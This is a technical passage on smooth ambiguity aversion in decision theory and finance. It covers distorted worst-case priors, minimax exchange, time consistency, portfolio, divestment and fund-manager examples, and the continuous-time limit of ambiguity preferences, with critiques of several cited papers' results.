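The last two penalties use relative entropy. As γ approaches zero, the penalty for moving away from μ becomes so large that the opponent keeps Q at μ, and the agent is ambiguity-neutral. As γ grows, the penalty shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches maxmin.

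The logarithmic case has a short proof. E_Q is the average under μ of the numbers (Q(θ)/μ(θ)) V_θ. An arithmetic average is never below the geometric one, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are. R is therefore smallest when Q(θ) is proportional to μ(θ)/V_θ. For all three functions, the minimising prior is proportional to μ(θ) φ′(V_θ), which is the planner's marginal weight on θ.

For the planned bet of 25/24, this prior is (0.4, 0.6), as in the last section. The expected payoff under this prior is €100, and the penalty multiplies it by 1.0206 to give €102.06, the certainty equivalent we found before.

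### Exchanging the maximum and the minimum

In this form the agent chooses a plan first and the opponent answers with a prior. Borgonovo and colleagues reverse the order, so that the opponent moves first:

max over plans of min over Q of R(Q, E_Q) = min over Q of max over plans of R(Q, E_Q).

The right-hand side is much easier to solve. For a given Q, R rises with E_Q for all three functions, so the best plan is the one that maximises expected utility under Q. This is an ordinary Bayesian problem, which the investor can solve with the same filtering methods as an ambiguity-neutral investor. We then compute the penalised value for each Q, and Q* is the prior with the lowest value.

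Moving second can only help the opponent, so the left-hand side is never larger than the right. For equality, Borgonovo and colleagues rely on a minimax theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958. It requires the following:

- The set of possible models is compact, so the opponent has a worst prior to choose.
- R is quasi-convex in Q and varies continuously with expected utility.
- A mixture of two strategies is never worse than the worse of the two.

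With a power or logarithmic φ, expected utility must also be positive under every model. Power utility with relative risk aversion above 1 is negative, so it cannot be used with the power φ, although the paper states its result for that case too. The exponential φ does not require positive expected utility.

The condition on mixtures matters because the paper mainly concerns payoffs that are not concave. The proof infers the condition from the fact that utility increases with wealth, which does not imply it. Suppose a fund manager receives a bonus only if the fund ends above 6. One strategy ends at 10 after heads and 0 after tails, and another does the reverse. Putting half the fund in each strategy always ends at 5 and never earns the bonus, so the mixture is worse than either strategy alone.

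We can avoid the difficulty by first replacing the manager's utility with its concave envelope, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it, and then making the exchange. For the contract in the paper, a Bayesian manager's optimal final wealth almost surely falls where the utility equals its envelope, so the solution for the envelope also solves the original problem.

### The two-model bet with the opponent moving first

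Let q be the probability that Q assigns to G. A Bayesian with prior Q values the plan to bet L after the favourable signal at 100 + (40q − 16)L. She wants the largest bet if q exceeds 0.4 and no bet if q is below 0.4.

| q | Best bet under Q | Expected payoff | Penalty factor | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 100 | 1.250 | 125.00 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100 | 1.091 | 109.11 |
| 0.4 | any | 100 | 1.021 | 102.06 |
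| 0.5 | 5/4 | 105 | 1.000 | 105.00 |
| 0.6 | 5/4 | 110 | 1.021 | 112.27 |

The value is lowest at Q* = (0.4, 0.6), where it equals the value of the best plan, as the exchange requires. But Q* does not determine how much to bet, since at q = 0.4 the Bayesian is indifferent between all bet sizes. She is still indifferent after the signal g, when her beliefs are (8/11, 3/11).

The opponent's choice, Q*, must be the worst prior for the chosen plan, so its probabilities must be proportional to 1/(100 + 24L) and 1/(100 − 16L). These are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.6 only if the size L is 25/24. A saddle point is a pair of choices, each best against the other.

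The indifference comes from linear utility, which the investor's problem excludes. Suppose instead that u(x) = √x, that φ is still the logarithm, and that the amounts 100 + 30L and 100 − 80L are certain once we know the model. The planner then bets 0.48, and Q* is (0.476, 0.524). After g, Q* becomes (0.784, 0.216), and an expected-utility agent with these beliefs has a unique best bet of 0.48.

### Does this restore dynamic consistency?

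Borgonovo and colleagues say the nested structure "restores dynamic consistency" because the inner problem is an ordinary Bayesian one. We can test this with two agents who both use the square-root utility and made the same plan before the signal.

The first adopts Q* as her beliefs and becomes ambiguity-neutral. After g she updates Q* by Bayes' rule, maximises expected utility, and bets 0.48. As an expected-utility agent, she will never want to revise her plan.

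The second agent keeps her own prior and φ. After g her posterior is (0.8, 0.2), and she solves the smooth problem again for the rest of the plan, which gives a best bet of 1/3. She can also use the min-max method, but it gives her a new distorted prior of (0.766, 0.234), because the opponent now starts from her posterior and can no longer take into account what she would have received after the other signal. The contrast is even sharper with linear utility, where both agents have distorted weights of 8/11 and 3/11 after g, yet one bets 25/24 and the other 1/3 because their saddle conditions differ.

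The exchange shows that two ways of writing the first-date problem have the same solution, but it cannot change the agent's preferences at a later date. The method therefore computes the commitment plan. The paper contrasts its approach with work on committed strategies, but it also solves the commitment problem, because it maximises the first-date smooth value over all strategies that respond to prices. Mazzon and Tankov (2024), in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, use the same representation and say explicitly that they drop time consistency and assume that the agent commits to her first strategy.

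"Time-consistent" can thus describe the solution of the inner problem or the preferences of the investor who set it. The solution is time-consistent, which is useful because she can work backwards from the last date to compute a plan that she could not otherwise compute. Her preferences are not time-consistent unless she gives up φ and replaces her own prior with Q*.

Giving them up affects how agents respond to offers that the plan did not cover. After g, the first agent in the linear version values her position at 8/11 × 131.25 + 3/11 × 16.67 = €100, and would sell it to a stranger for anything more. That is below both the planner's minimum price of €104.14 and the smooth rule's €119.50.

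Like the smooth rule's weights, Q* depends on more than the evidence. In the variation that pays €200 or €50 after the unfavourable signal, Q* is (1/3, 2/3) instead of (0.4, 0.6). For the investor who fixed a schedule of stock holdings for ten years, with r = 2 and a = 9, Q* is normal, with the same standard deviation as her prior but a mean return of 1.9% a year instead of 5%. An ambiguity-neutral investor who expected 1.9% would hold the same 17.9% of her wealth in the stock. If the ambiguity-averse investor solved the problem again with two years left and the same prior, the mean of Q* would be 3.5%, so she would appear more optimistic without having learned anything.

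### Power functions and long horizons

An earlier route to the same result uses inequalities between averages. Bäuerle and Mahayni (2023), in *Optimal Investment in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, give the investor power functions for both risk and ambiguity, with exponents r and a as before. If r is below 1, she maximises

( Σ_θ μ(θ) ( E_θ[X^(1−r)] )^p )^(1/p), with p = (1 − a)/(1 − r),

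where X is her final wealth. When p is above 1, which makes her ambiguity-seeking, this expression is a norm, a standard measure of the size of a function. A classical duality theorem writes a norm as the largest weighted sum over a certain set of weights. When p is below 1, she is ambiguity-averse. The underlying inequality then reverses and gives a minimum instead:

min over Q of Σ_θ Q(θ) E_θ[X^(1−r)], subject to ( Σ_θ μ(θ) (Q(θ)/μ(θ))^q )^(1/q) ≥ 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

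These weights need not add up to one. Their total is the penalty factor for the power function with λ = p, so dividing each weight by this total gives a prior. Bäuerle and Mahayni prove that the maximum and minimum can be interchanged if the prior μ has bounded support. The investor's best strategy is then that of an ambiguity-neutral investor with the same r and the prior Q*. Similar results hold when r or a exceeds 1, with some of the maxima and minima reversed.

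They examine a stock with a volatility of 15% and a drift that is equally likely to be 3% or 9% a year. The Merton share, the fraction of her wealth the investor would hold in the stock if she knew the drift, is three times as large for the high drift as for the low one. When she doesn't know the drift, the fraction she holds at every moment is a weighted average of the two Merton shares. Ambiguity aversion changes only the weights, through Q*.

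For r = ½ they derive a formula that is easy to solve. An investor with this r is so bold that her Merton shares are an unrealistic 267% and 800%, but the weights show how the horizon matters. The table compares an ambiguity-neutral investor with one for whom a = 0.75.

| Horizon | Probability of high drift under Q* | Initial weight on the high-drift share, neutral | Initial weight on the high-drift share, averse |
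|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 10 years | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 50 years | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Over 50 years, Q* gives the high drift a probability of one in two hundred, yet the investor starts with almost the same holding as someone certain that the drift is high. When r is below 1, the gains from a high drift over that period are large enough to dominate her expected utility even at that probability. When r is above 1, the utility losses under a low drift dominate instead, so she starts as if she knew the drift was the lowest possible. In both cases the prior and φ hardly affect her initial holding. Only a logarithmic investor, with r = a = 1, avoids this effect, because her holding depends on her current estimate of the drift and not on the horizon.

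Bäuerle and Mahayni say the effect of ambiguity fades because a long horizon lets the investor learn the model perfectly. Learning cannot be the whole explanation, because an investor who must choose a constant share at the start, and so cannot use what she learns, moves to the same extreme as the horizon grows.

They also find that learning improves surprisingly little on choosing the best constant share in advance. For the logarithmic investor, their formulas give a growth rate of 8.0% a year with the constant share and about 8.3% with learning over ten years. If she knew the drift from the start, her average growth rate would be 10%. Ten years of prices are not enough to tell the drifts apart, since a difference of six percentage points is only about 1.3 standard errors of the average return. Over short horizons there is little time to learn, and over long ones both strategies begin near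 the same extreme, though they diverge later because the learning investor responds to prices. If her prior strongly favoured the wrong drift, she corrects it slowly.

### When to sell a stock or close a power plant

Mazzon and Tankov apply the method to one-time decisions, such as when to sell an asset. These decisions violate the conditions for the exchange in a new way, because a half-and-half mixture of "sell in year 2" and "sell in year 6" is not itself a date. They therefore let the agent choose a date at random, which makes mixtures possible, and prove the exchange for these random dates. If there are finitely many models and dates, every random rule has a non-random counterpart with the same expected payoff under each model, so a saddle point exists without randomisation. For more general sets of models, they prove only that the two values are equal.

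Their first example is a stock whose expected return is −5%, 5% or 15% a year, with equal prior probabilities and a safe rate of 2%. The owner is risk-neutral, learns about the return from the price, and can sell at the end of any of the next five years. Each euro of stock is worth €1.26 to her if she never sells, and would be worth €1.36 if she knew the return in advance. If she can sell after learning, its value is between the two, and is lower when the price is more volatile because she learns more slowly. As ambiguity aversion increases, Q* shifts towards the −5% return, the stock's value to her falls, and she sells at prices at which she would otherwise have kept it.

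In the second example, the owner of a coal-fired power plant does not know which climate policies governments will adopt. The scenarios come from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. They range from current policies to a "divergent net zero" scenario with a very high carbon price. Each year the owner observes a noisy signal, such as the level of emissions, and updates the scenarios' probabilities.

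If she knew the scenario from the start, she would run the plant for its full 30 years under current policies and close it at once under divergent net zero. When she has to learn the scenario, she closes the plant between the second and the eighth year under divergent net zero. Not knowing the scenario accounts for most of the loss in the plant's value. Ambiguity aversion reduces the value by a further 10–20%, depending on λ, and leads to earlier closure. With strong aversion, Q* puts most of its weight on divergent net zero.

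The exchange reduces the computation to a series of ordinary stopping problems, one for each candidate prior. A laptop solves each in about 40 seconds, and the search for Q* takes around 100 of them, or a little over an hour. The power function requires the plant's value to be positive in every scenario, so Mazzon and Tankov assume that the owner can recover 30% of her investment when she closes it. An exponential φ would not need this assumption. They print the penalty for the exponential case with a minus sign, but it should be a plus, because a minus would reward the opponent for moving away from μ.

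### A fund manager with a bonus

In the main application of Borgonovo and colleagues, a manager invests a fund of 10 for ten years. She receives a fixed fee of 0.02 plus 20% of the fund's final value above 1. The safe rate is 2%, the stock's volatility is 30%, and her relative risk aversion is 0.5. The stock returns either 3% or 9% a year, and she gives the higher return a probability of 0.8.

The bonus makes her utility flat below the benchmark of 1 and concave above it. Finishing just below the benchmark would cost money and earn her nothing. Under her best plan, the fund ends either well above the benchmark or at zero. She compares market outcomes by the ratio of state price to probability, where the state price is today's cost of securing one euro in that outcome. She buys wealth where this ratio is low and none where it is above a cutoff.

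With an exponential φ, the probability that Q* gives to the higher return falls as γ rises:

| γ | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the 9% return under Q* | 0.799 | 0.694 | 0.563 | 0.294 | 0.090 |

The manager holds less stock as a result, so Borgonovo and colleagues describe ambiguity aversion as a constraint on the risk-taking that bonuses encourage. But ambiguity aversion also lowers the cutoff, so the fund ends at zero over a wider range of state prices. Greater risk aversion raises the cutoff, so the fund's clients might not see the two kinds of caution as interchangeable.

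For the power φ the reported changes are much larger. The probability of the higher return falls from 0.8 to 0.733 when relative ambiguity aversion (1 − λ) is only 0.01, and to 0.086 when it is 2.2. The figure of 0.733 is inconsistent with the paper's own formula. Q* must be proportional to μ(θ) V_θ^(−0.01), and such a small exponent hardly changes the weights unless V_θ differs enormously between the two models. The fee alone gives the manager a utility of 0.28, and her expected utility could not exceed about 4.4 even if she knew that the return was 9%. The two values of V_θ therefore differ by a factor of less than 16, so Q* cannot give the higher return a probability below 0.795.

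The paper uses the same calculation in an experiment that varies the prior, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion, and finds that ambiguity aversion has by far the largest effect on Q*. That ranking needs to be recomputed. The direction of the effect does not depend on these figures, because a concave φ always moves weight towards the model in which the manager does worse.

### A criterion that needs another method

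The method works because the problem inside the minimum is an ordinary expected-utility problem. Many investors and regulators judge a portfolio by its mean and variance instead, and variance is not an expected utility, since it measures distances from a mean that itself depends on the strategy. Bäuerle and MacKay (2026), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, observe that this criterion "cannot be treated in the same way". Their investor maximises

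mean of X − κ × (average variance within the models) − η × (variance of the models' means).

The weight κ measures her aversion to risk, and η measures her aversion to ambiguity. She is ambiguity-averse if η is larger than κ. If the two weights are equal, the last two terms add up to the ordinary variance.

Even an ambiguity-neutral investor of this kind is inconsistent. In the two-model bet, suppose the model and the signal together determine the amounts, and let κ = η = 0.002. She plans to bet 1.02 but wants to bet 1.03 after signal g. If we raise η to 0.004, she plans to bet 0.72 but wants to bet only 0.52 after the signal. A different prior could not remove the first change of plan, because that change does not come from her attitude to ambiguity.

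Bäuerle and MacKay use a different minimum. The variance of X is the smallest average squared distance of X from a fixed target, and the best target is the mean. They set a separate target for each model and one for the overall mean, and solve for the investor's best final wealth with the targets held fixed. They then require each model's target to equal her expected wealth under that model. With finitely many models, this gives one linear equation per model. A continuous prior gives an integral equation, which they solve explicitly for a single stock with a normal prior and a one-year horizon.

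The solution keeps the original prior throughout and adds a hedging term to the strategy of an ambiguity-neutral investor, who learns from prices by Bayes' rule. With a single stock and finitely many models, this term reduces the investor's stock holding if her expected wealth is higher in models with a higher return. Like the distorted prior, the term is part of a plan that the investor evaluates once, at the first date.

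In their example, the stock returns 3% or 9% a year with a volatility of 20%, and the horizon is three months. With κ = η = 1, the variance of the investor's final wealth is 0.0056. Raising η to 200 lowers it to 0.0013, while κ = 2 and η = 5 give 0.0014. Over three months, ordinary price movements are much larger than the difference between the two possible average returns, so the penalty on ambiguity must be very large to change the portfolio as much as a modest increase in risk aversion does.

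## Continuous trading: what happens when the time step shrinks

The fund manager and the mean-variance investor judged their plans once, at the first date. The recursive agent of an earlier section judges her plan again in every period and never wants to change it. Her model requires the modeller to choose a period length. Investors can trade at any moment, and portfolio problems are often easiest to solve in continuous time, so a modeller would like to let the period shrink to zero. But if φ stays the same as the period shrinks, the agent's ambiguity aversion disappears.

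### One position, valued in more and more steps

The stock has an expected return of 5% above the safe rate, a volatility of 20% and a prior standard deviation of five percentage points. An investor with r = 2 and a = 9 starts with €100 and keeps half of her wealth in the stock for ten years. She learns about the drift from prices but never changes the share. Hansen and Miao (2018) solve the recursion exactly for someone who learns a drift in this way and cares only about final wealth, so we can calculate what the position is worth to her for any time step.

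If she applies the recursion once, over the whole ten years, the position is worth €90.48 to her, and she would rather own no stock. The value rises to €109.50 with yearly steps, €112.34 with monthly steps and €112.60 with daily steps. An ambiguity-neutral investor, with a = r = 2, values it at €112.61 for any number of steps.

The reason is that expected growth shrinks faster than noise as the time step gets shorter. Let D be the length of a step and V the value of her plan now. Under model θ, V is expected to grow by m_θ D over the step, where m_θ is its drift. Noise in prices adds a random change with a standard deviation proportional to √D. For this stock, a day's noise is 1.26% of the price, while the expected daily return differs by only 0.02 percentage points between two models one standard deviation apart.

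The penalty for risk depends on the variance of the noise, which is proportional to D. There are T/D steps in T years, so the penalties add up to the same total whatever the step. The penalty for ambiguity depends on how much the expected value varies across models. Expanding the certainty equivalent for small D gives

φ⁻¹( Σ_θ μ(θ | h) φ(V + m_θ D) ) ≈ V + m̄ D − ½ A S² D².

Here m̄ and S² are the posterior mean and variance of m_θ, and A = −φ″(V)/φ′(V) is the agent's aversion to ambiguity. The last term is the whole effect of a curved φ. Over T/D steps it adds up to about ½ A S² T D, which vanishes with D. (The risk penalty is the same under every model to this order, so the formula omits it.)

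Skiadas (2013) generalized this in *Smooth Ambiguity Aversion toward Small Risks and Continuous-Time Recursive Utility*. If uncertainty comes from Brownian noise or from Poisson jumps (sudden moves that arrive at some average rate), the smooth certainty equivalent is approximately an expected-utility one. The continuous-time limit is then the recursive utility of Kreps and Porteus, which has no separate aversion to ambiguity. With jumps, the models differ in how often the jumps come, and over a short step that difference is again proportional to D.

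The result holds only if news arrives gradually or in unpredictable jumps. If a company will announce its earnings at noon on a known day, the time step containing noon may resolve a large disagreement between models, however short the step is. A fixed φ still matters in that step, as it did when a single signal preceded the two-model bet.

### Scaling the aversion by the step

One remedy is to make the agent more averse to ambiguity when the step is shorter. Let φ(x) = −exp(−(k/D)x), where k is a positive constant. The certainty equivalent across models is then

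−(D/k) ln Σ_θ μ(θ | h) exp( −(k/D)(V + m_θ D) ) = V + D × [ −(1/k) ln Σ_θ μ(θ | h) exp(−k m_θ) ].

The D in k/D cancels the D in m_θ D, so the bracket does not depend on the step. The bracket replaces the average drift m̄ and, by Jensen's inequality, is never larger than m̄. If the posterior of m_θ is normal, the bracket equals m̄ − ½ k S². As k grows, the bracket approaches the lowest drift among the models, which gives a continuous-time form of maxmin. For some posteriors the sum is infinite when k is large, so k has an upper limit in those cases.

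In the last two columns of the table, the investor with half her wealth in the stock has an extra aversion a − r of 7 for a step of one year and 7/D for a step of D years.

| Length of a step | Value with a = 9 | Scaled a | Value with scaled a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | €90.48 | 2.7 | €110.17 |
| 5 years | €99.33 | 3.4 | €109.82 |
| 1 year | €109.50 | 9 | €109.50 |
| 1 month | €112.34 | 86 | €109.43 |
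| 1 trading day | €112.60 | 1,766 | €109.42 |

### Three ways to keep ambiguity in the limit

Hansen and Sargent (2011), in *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time*, derived the scaling differently. Their decision maker doubts both the model's description of how things change and her own probabilities for what she cannot observe. As with the distorted prior, we can imagine an opponent who picks the worst probabilities and incurs a penalty proportional to their relative entropy. Hansen and Sargent use statistical detection theory, which measures how easily two models can be distinguished using data, to decide how the penalty on hidden quantities should change as the step shrinks. According to Suzuki (2016), in *A Continuous-Time Asset Pricing Model with Smooth Ambiguity Preferences*, Gindrat and Lefoll also let ambiguity aversion grow without limit in a 2011 paper.

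Hansen and Miao (2018) explain why the two doubts need different treatment. When the opponent distorts the distribution of the next price change over a short step of length D, both the damage and the relative entropy are proportional to D. The distortion therefore survives in the limit, where it has the same effect as extra risk aversion. When the opponent distorts the posterior over models, the damage is still proportional to D, but the relative entropy between the two posteriors does not depend on D. With a fixed penalty per unit of entropy, the penalty outweighs the damage as D shrinks, and the opponent stops distorting the posterior. Hansen and Miao therefore multiply the penalty by D. They also divide the exponent of a power function for ambiguity by D, and show that the two scalings agree when utility is logarithmic.

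Scaling the penalty with the time step also works for doubts about volatility. *New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting* (2021) shows that the opponent can distort only the drift in the limit if the penalty is constant, but can also distort the volatility if the penalty is proportional to the time step.

Suzuki (2018), in *Continuous-time smooth ambiguity preferences*, avoids scaling by changing the preferences. His agent averages the models' certainty equivalents without transforming them, but shifts weight towards the worse models. With two models, if the better one has posterior probability η, the 2016 draft gives it a weight of η^(1+α), where α is positive for an ambiguity-averse agent. This weight depends on which model is better for the agent, not on how much better, so it stays the same as the gap between the models shrinks with the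 time step.

As a side effect, this choice can lead the agent to hold no stock even when its average drift is above the safe return. Suppose a stock's drift relative to the safe account is equally likely to be 9% or −3% a year, and α = 1.3. If the agent buys, she gives the higher drift a weight of 0.20 and expects to lose 0.6% a year. If she sells short, she gains when the drift is low, so she gives the lower drift a weight of 0.20 and expects to lose 6.6% a year. If she ignores what she will learn from later prices, she therefore holds no stock, although its average drift is 3%. With the scaled φ she would buy at least a little, because her weights approach the posterior as the position shrinks.

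Suzuki's draft reproduces the results of Ju and Miao's economy with hidden booms and recessions. With α = 1.3, the model matches the average safe rate of 2.66% and the average excess return of 5.75% in American data from 1871 to 1993. The consumer's average probability of a boom falls only from 95.6% to 92.4%. With α = 0, the excess return is 0.49%. However, the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on the other preference parameters. If risk aversion and the reluctance to shift consumption over time are both 3.5, raising α from 0 to 1.3 lifts the excess return only from 0.61% to 0.62%.

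Ju and Miao needed a = 8.864 in a model with annual steps. By the expansion above, the same a in a monthly version should produce roughly a twelfth of the ambiguity premium, whereas α does not depend on the step.

### The equation for the best plan

In continuous time, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation takes the place of working backwards from the last date. It relates the value of a plan now to its value a moment later. Under the best plan, the decision-maker's gain from consuming now and her expected gain from the change in value, after penalties, add up to zero, and no other action gives a larger sum.

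Hansen and Miao (2022), in *Asset pricing under smooth ambiguity in continuous time*, solve this equation for an investor who learns a stock's drift from its price. As before, m is the posterior mean of the drift above the safe rate, v its posterior variance and s the volatility. She chooses the share π of her wealth x to hold in the stock and the fraction c to consume each year. In their main case (ρ = 1), ln V = ln x + J(m, v). With i for the safe rate and δ for her rate of impatience, J solves

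0 = max over π and c of { δ(ln c − J) + G − ½(r − 1)s²w² − ½ k v w² }, where

G = i − c + πm − ½π²s² + ½ J_mm v²/s² − J_v v²/s²  and  w = π + J_m v/s².

The subscripts denote derivatives. G is the growth rate of ln V she expects under her posterior. Its last two terms arise because her estimate m moves with prices and her uncertainty v falls over time. The number w measures how strongly her value responds to a surprise in the stock's return. A return one percentage point above her expectation raises her wealth by π per cent and also raises her estimate of the drift, which improves or worsens her future prospects. The last two terms inside the braces are penalties for risk and ambiguity. The ambiguity penalty is the bracket from the last section, evaluated for a normal posterior, because the drift of ln V under model θ differs from its average by w(θ − m).

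The posterior enters the equation through m and v, which contain all the information in past prices that is relevant to the future. At any later date, the investor therefore faces the same equation with the same function J, evaluated at her current m and v. Because she always gains from a higher value a moment later, the solution is time-consistent, as in the discrete recursion. Guan and colleagues draw the same contrast with their own objective. Their equilibrium needed a separate function V_θ for every drift, whereas one function J is enough here.

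The best share in the stock is

π = m / (r s² + k v) − J_m (v/s²) × ((r − 1)s² + k v) / (r s² + k v).

The first term is the myopic demand. In it, ambiguity aversion acts like extra risk aversion of k v/s², which shrinks as she learns. The second term hedges against changes in her estimate of the drift.

### A worked example, and the price of risk

Hansen and Miao's 2022 example uses r = 5, a safe rate of 2%, a volatility of 18% and an impatience rate of 1%. The prior standard deviation of the drift is ten percentage points, and the horizon is 25 years. The table gives the percentage of wealth held in the stock per percentage point of expected excess return.

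| k | Myopic demand | Hedging demand | Total | Fall in the expected excess return under the worst-case posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.17 | −5.06 | 1.11 | 0% |
| 3 | 5.21 | −4.68 | 0.53 | 18% |
| 6 | 4.50 | −4.34 | 0.17 | 31% |

If the investor expects the stock to beat the safe account by 5% a year, she holds about 6%, 3% and 1% of her wealth in the stock. Her hedging demand is negative because a bad return also lowers her estimate of later returns. Ambiguity aversion reduces the size of both the myopic and hedging demands, but it reduces the myopic demand by more, so the total falls.

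With an infinite horizon and k = 6, the total becomes −0.28, so she sells short a stock that she expects to beat the safe account, which Guan and colleagues' equilibrium investor never did. Her value still rises with the stock, since w is about 5.3 per unit of m. Good returns improve her later opportunities so much that she can bet slightly against the stock now and gain from the bet when those opportunities worsen. A very wide prior, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, has the same effect even at 25 years, where the total at k = 3 is −1.20.

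The worst-case posterior in the last column comes from solving the opponent's problem again at every moment. The solution multiplies each model's weight by a factor proportional to exp(−k m_θ). With a normal posterior, this lowers the mean from m to m − k v w and leaves the variance unchanged.

These beliefs differ from the distorted prior Q*, which the agent fixed once and then updated by Bayes' rule. For the investor who keeps half her wealth in the stock for ten years, with k = 7, the worst-case estimate of the drift starts at 3.58% instead of 5%. If the stock then returns 5% a year above the safe rate for eight years, Bayes' rule would move that estimate to 4.05%, but the recursion gives 4.37%. *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* (2010) describes a similar pattern in a family of related models, where worst-case beliefs about observed signals are time-consistent but those about hidden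 states are not in three cases out of four. The recursive investor's plan is still time-consistent because it depends on what she will observe, not on the hidden drift itself.

For asset prices, the central quantity is the price of risk, the extra expected return that investors require for each unit of volatility. Hansen and Miao show that it has two parts:

- The first compensates for risk. It is ρ times the volatility of consumption plus (r − ρ) times the volatility of the agent's value.
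- The second compensates for ambiguity. When prices are the only signal, it is the gap between the posterior mean of the drift and its worst-case mean, divided by the volatility.

In the example with k = 3 and a 25-year horizon, the expected excess return is 5%. At her best holding, this equals the return she requires, so we can divide it into its parts. About 0.1 percentage points compensate for the risk to her current consumption, 4.0 for the risk to the value of everything later, and 0.9 for ambiguity.

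When ρ = 1 and all the hidden quantities are normally distributed, the ambiguity part depends on how uncertain she is but not on her current estimate, so it falls predictably as she learns. When the economy instead switches between hidden booms and recessions, the ambiguity part rises and falls with her uncertainty about the current regime, as in Ju and Miao's annual model.

### How firm the limit is

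Hansen and Miao call their derivation heuristic. They take the limit of the one-step formula and do not prove that the discrete-time values converge to the continuous-time value. Kraft and Seifried, in *Stochastic Differential Utility as the Continuous-Time Limit of Recursive Utility*, proved a convergence theorem for recursive utility without ambiguity. The exact solution for final wealth in the table of steps above supports the scaled limit in one case.

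Even with a fixed time step, an infinite-horizon recursion may have no solution. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) finds that, with Ju and Miao's parameters, the discrete-time smooth-ambiguity recursion has exactly one solution within a broad class, and iterating the recursion converges to it. For some other parameter values, no solution exists. Under smooth ambiguity, the threshold beyond which this happens depends on how long recessions last, but in the maxmin limit it does not.

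*Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity* (2025) applies smooth ambiguity to a firm's inventory in continuous time, and justifies the model on the grounds that a decision maker can learn an urn's fixed composition from repeated draws. The portfolio papers by Borgonovo and colleagues and by Bäuerle and MacKay evaluate the whole plan at the first date, so the vanishing correction does not arise in them.

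### Is k still a taste?

Suzuki objects that attitudes to ambiguity, like attitudes to risk, are part of a person's nature and should not depend on the modeller's time step. The investor in the table needed an ambiguity aversion of 1,766 at daily steps to behave as she did with an aversion of 9 at yearly steps.

Hansen and Miao answer with an analogy to discounting. An agent who applies a discount factor of 0.95 to next year applies a factor very close to 1 to tomorrow. In the limit, the factor for a single moment is exactly 1, but she still discounts the future at the same rate. Similarly, they argue, it is a mistake to read k/D as infinite aversion, because k still determines the penalty for her uncertainty about the drift.

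The analogy holds for positions whose uncertainty resolves gradually, for which the last column of the table of steps barely changes, but it fails when uncertainty resolves at once. The trick coin from the first section pays €100 with a chance of 0.8 or 0.2 to an agent with utility √x. With k = 0.1 and yearly steps, φ is −exp(−0.1x) and the bet is worth €20.76, as before. It is worth €6.64 with monthly steps and €4.11 with daily steps, almost the €4 it is worth to a maxmin agent. The toss takes place within one step, so reducing D does not narrow the gap between the two models, but it still increases the aversion. Discounting avoids this problem because the value of €100 due in a year does not depend on how finely we divide the year.

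A modeller therefore cannot estimate k by offering people bets on urns, and an agent with a scaled φ would value scheduled announcements at close to their worst case. Hansen and Miao accept that there is no perfect way to carry ambiguity aversion from one time step to another. Their main defence of their choice is that it gives a tractable limit.

Their other reply, which goes back to Hansen and Sargent's work on robustness, changes what k is meant to measure. Each value of k implies a worst-case posterior, so we can ask whether that posterior is believable. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use detection theory to quantify how much misspecification an agent should fear, given her data. If a statistician looking at a record of returns would often be wrong about which of two models produced it, the agent has reason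 to worry about both.

A statistician who uses N years of prices with volatility s to choose between two drifts that differ by d will choose wrongly with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −d√N/(2s). In the 25-year example, k = 3 lowers an expected excess return of 5% by 0.9 percentage points, and k = 6 lowers it by 1.55. With 100 years of data, the statistician would choose wrongly 40% of the time for k = 3 and 33% of the time for k = 6, compared with 50% for guessing. The data could not easily refute either degree of pessimism. The investor's actual distortion shrinks as she learns, which would make it even harder to detect.

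Choosing k to match a target error rate gives a principled basis for its value, but it also makes k depend on the length of the record. With 25 years of data, the error rate for k = 6 rises to 41%, so a modeller who always aimed for the same error rate would give a larger k to an investor with less data. Two people with the same temperament but records of different lengths would then be assigned different values of k, and comparing those values would not show which of them dislikes ambiguity more.
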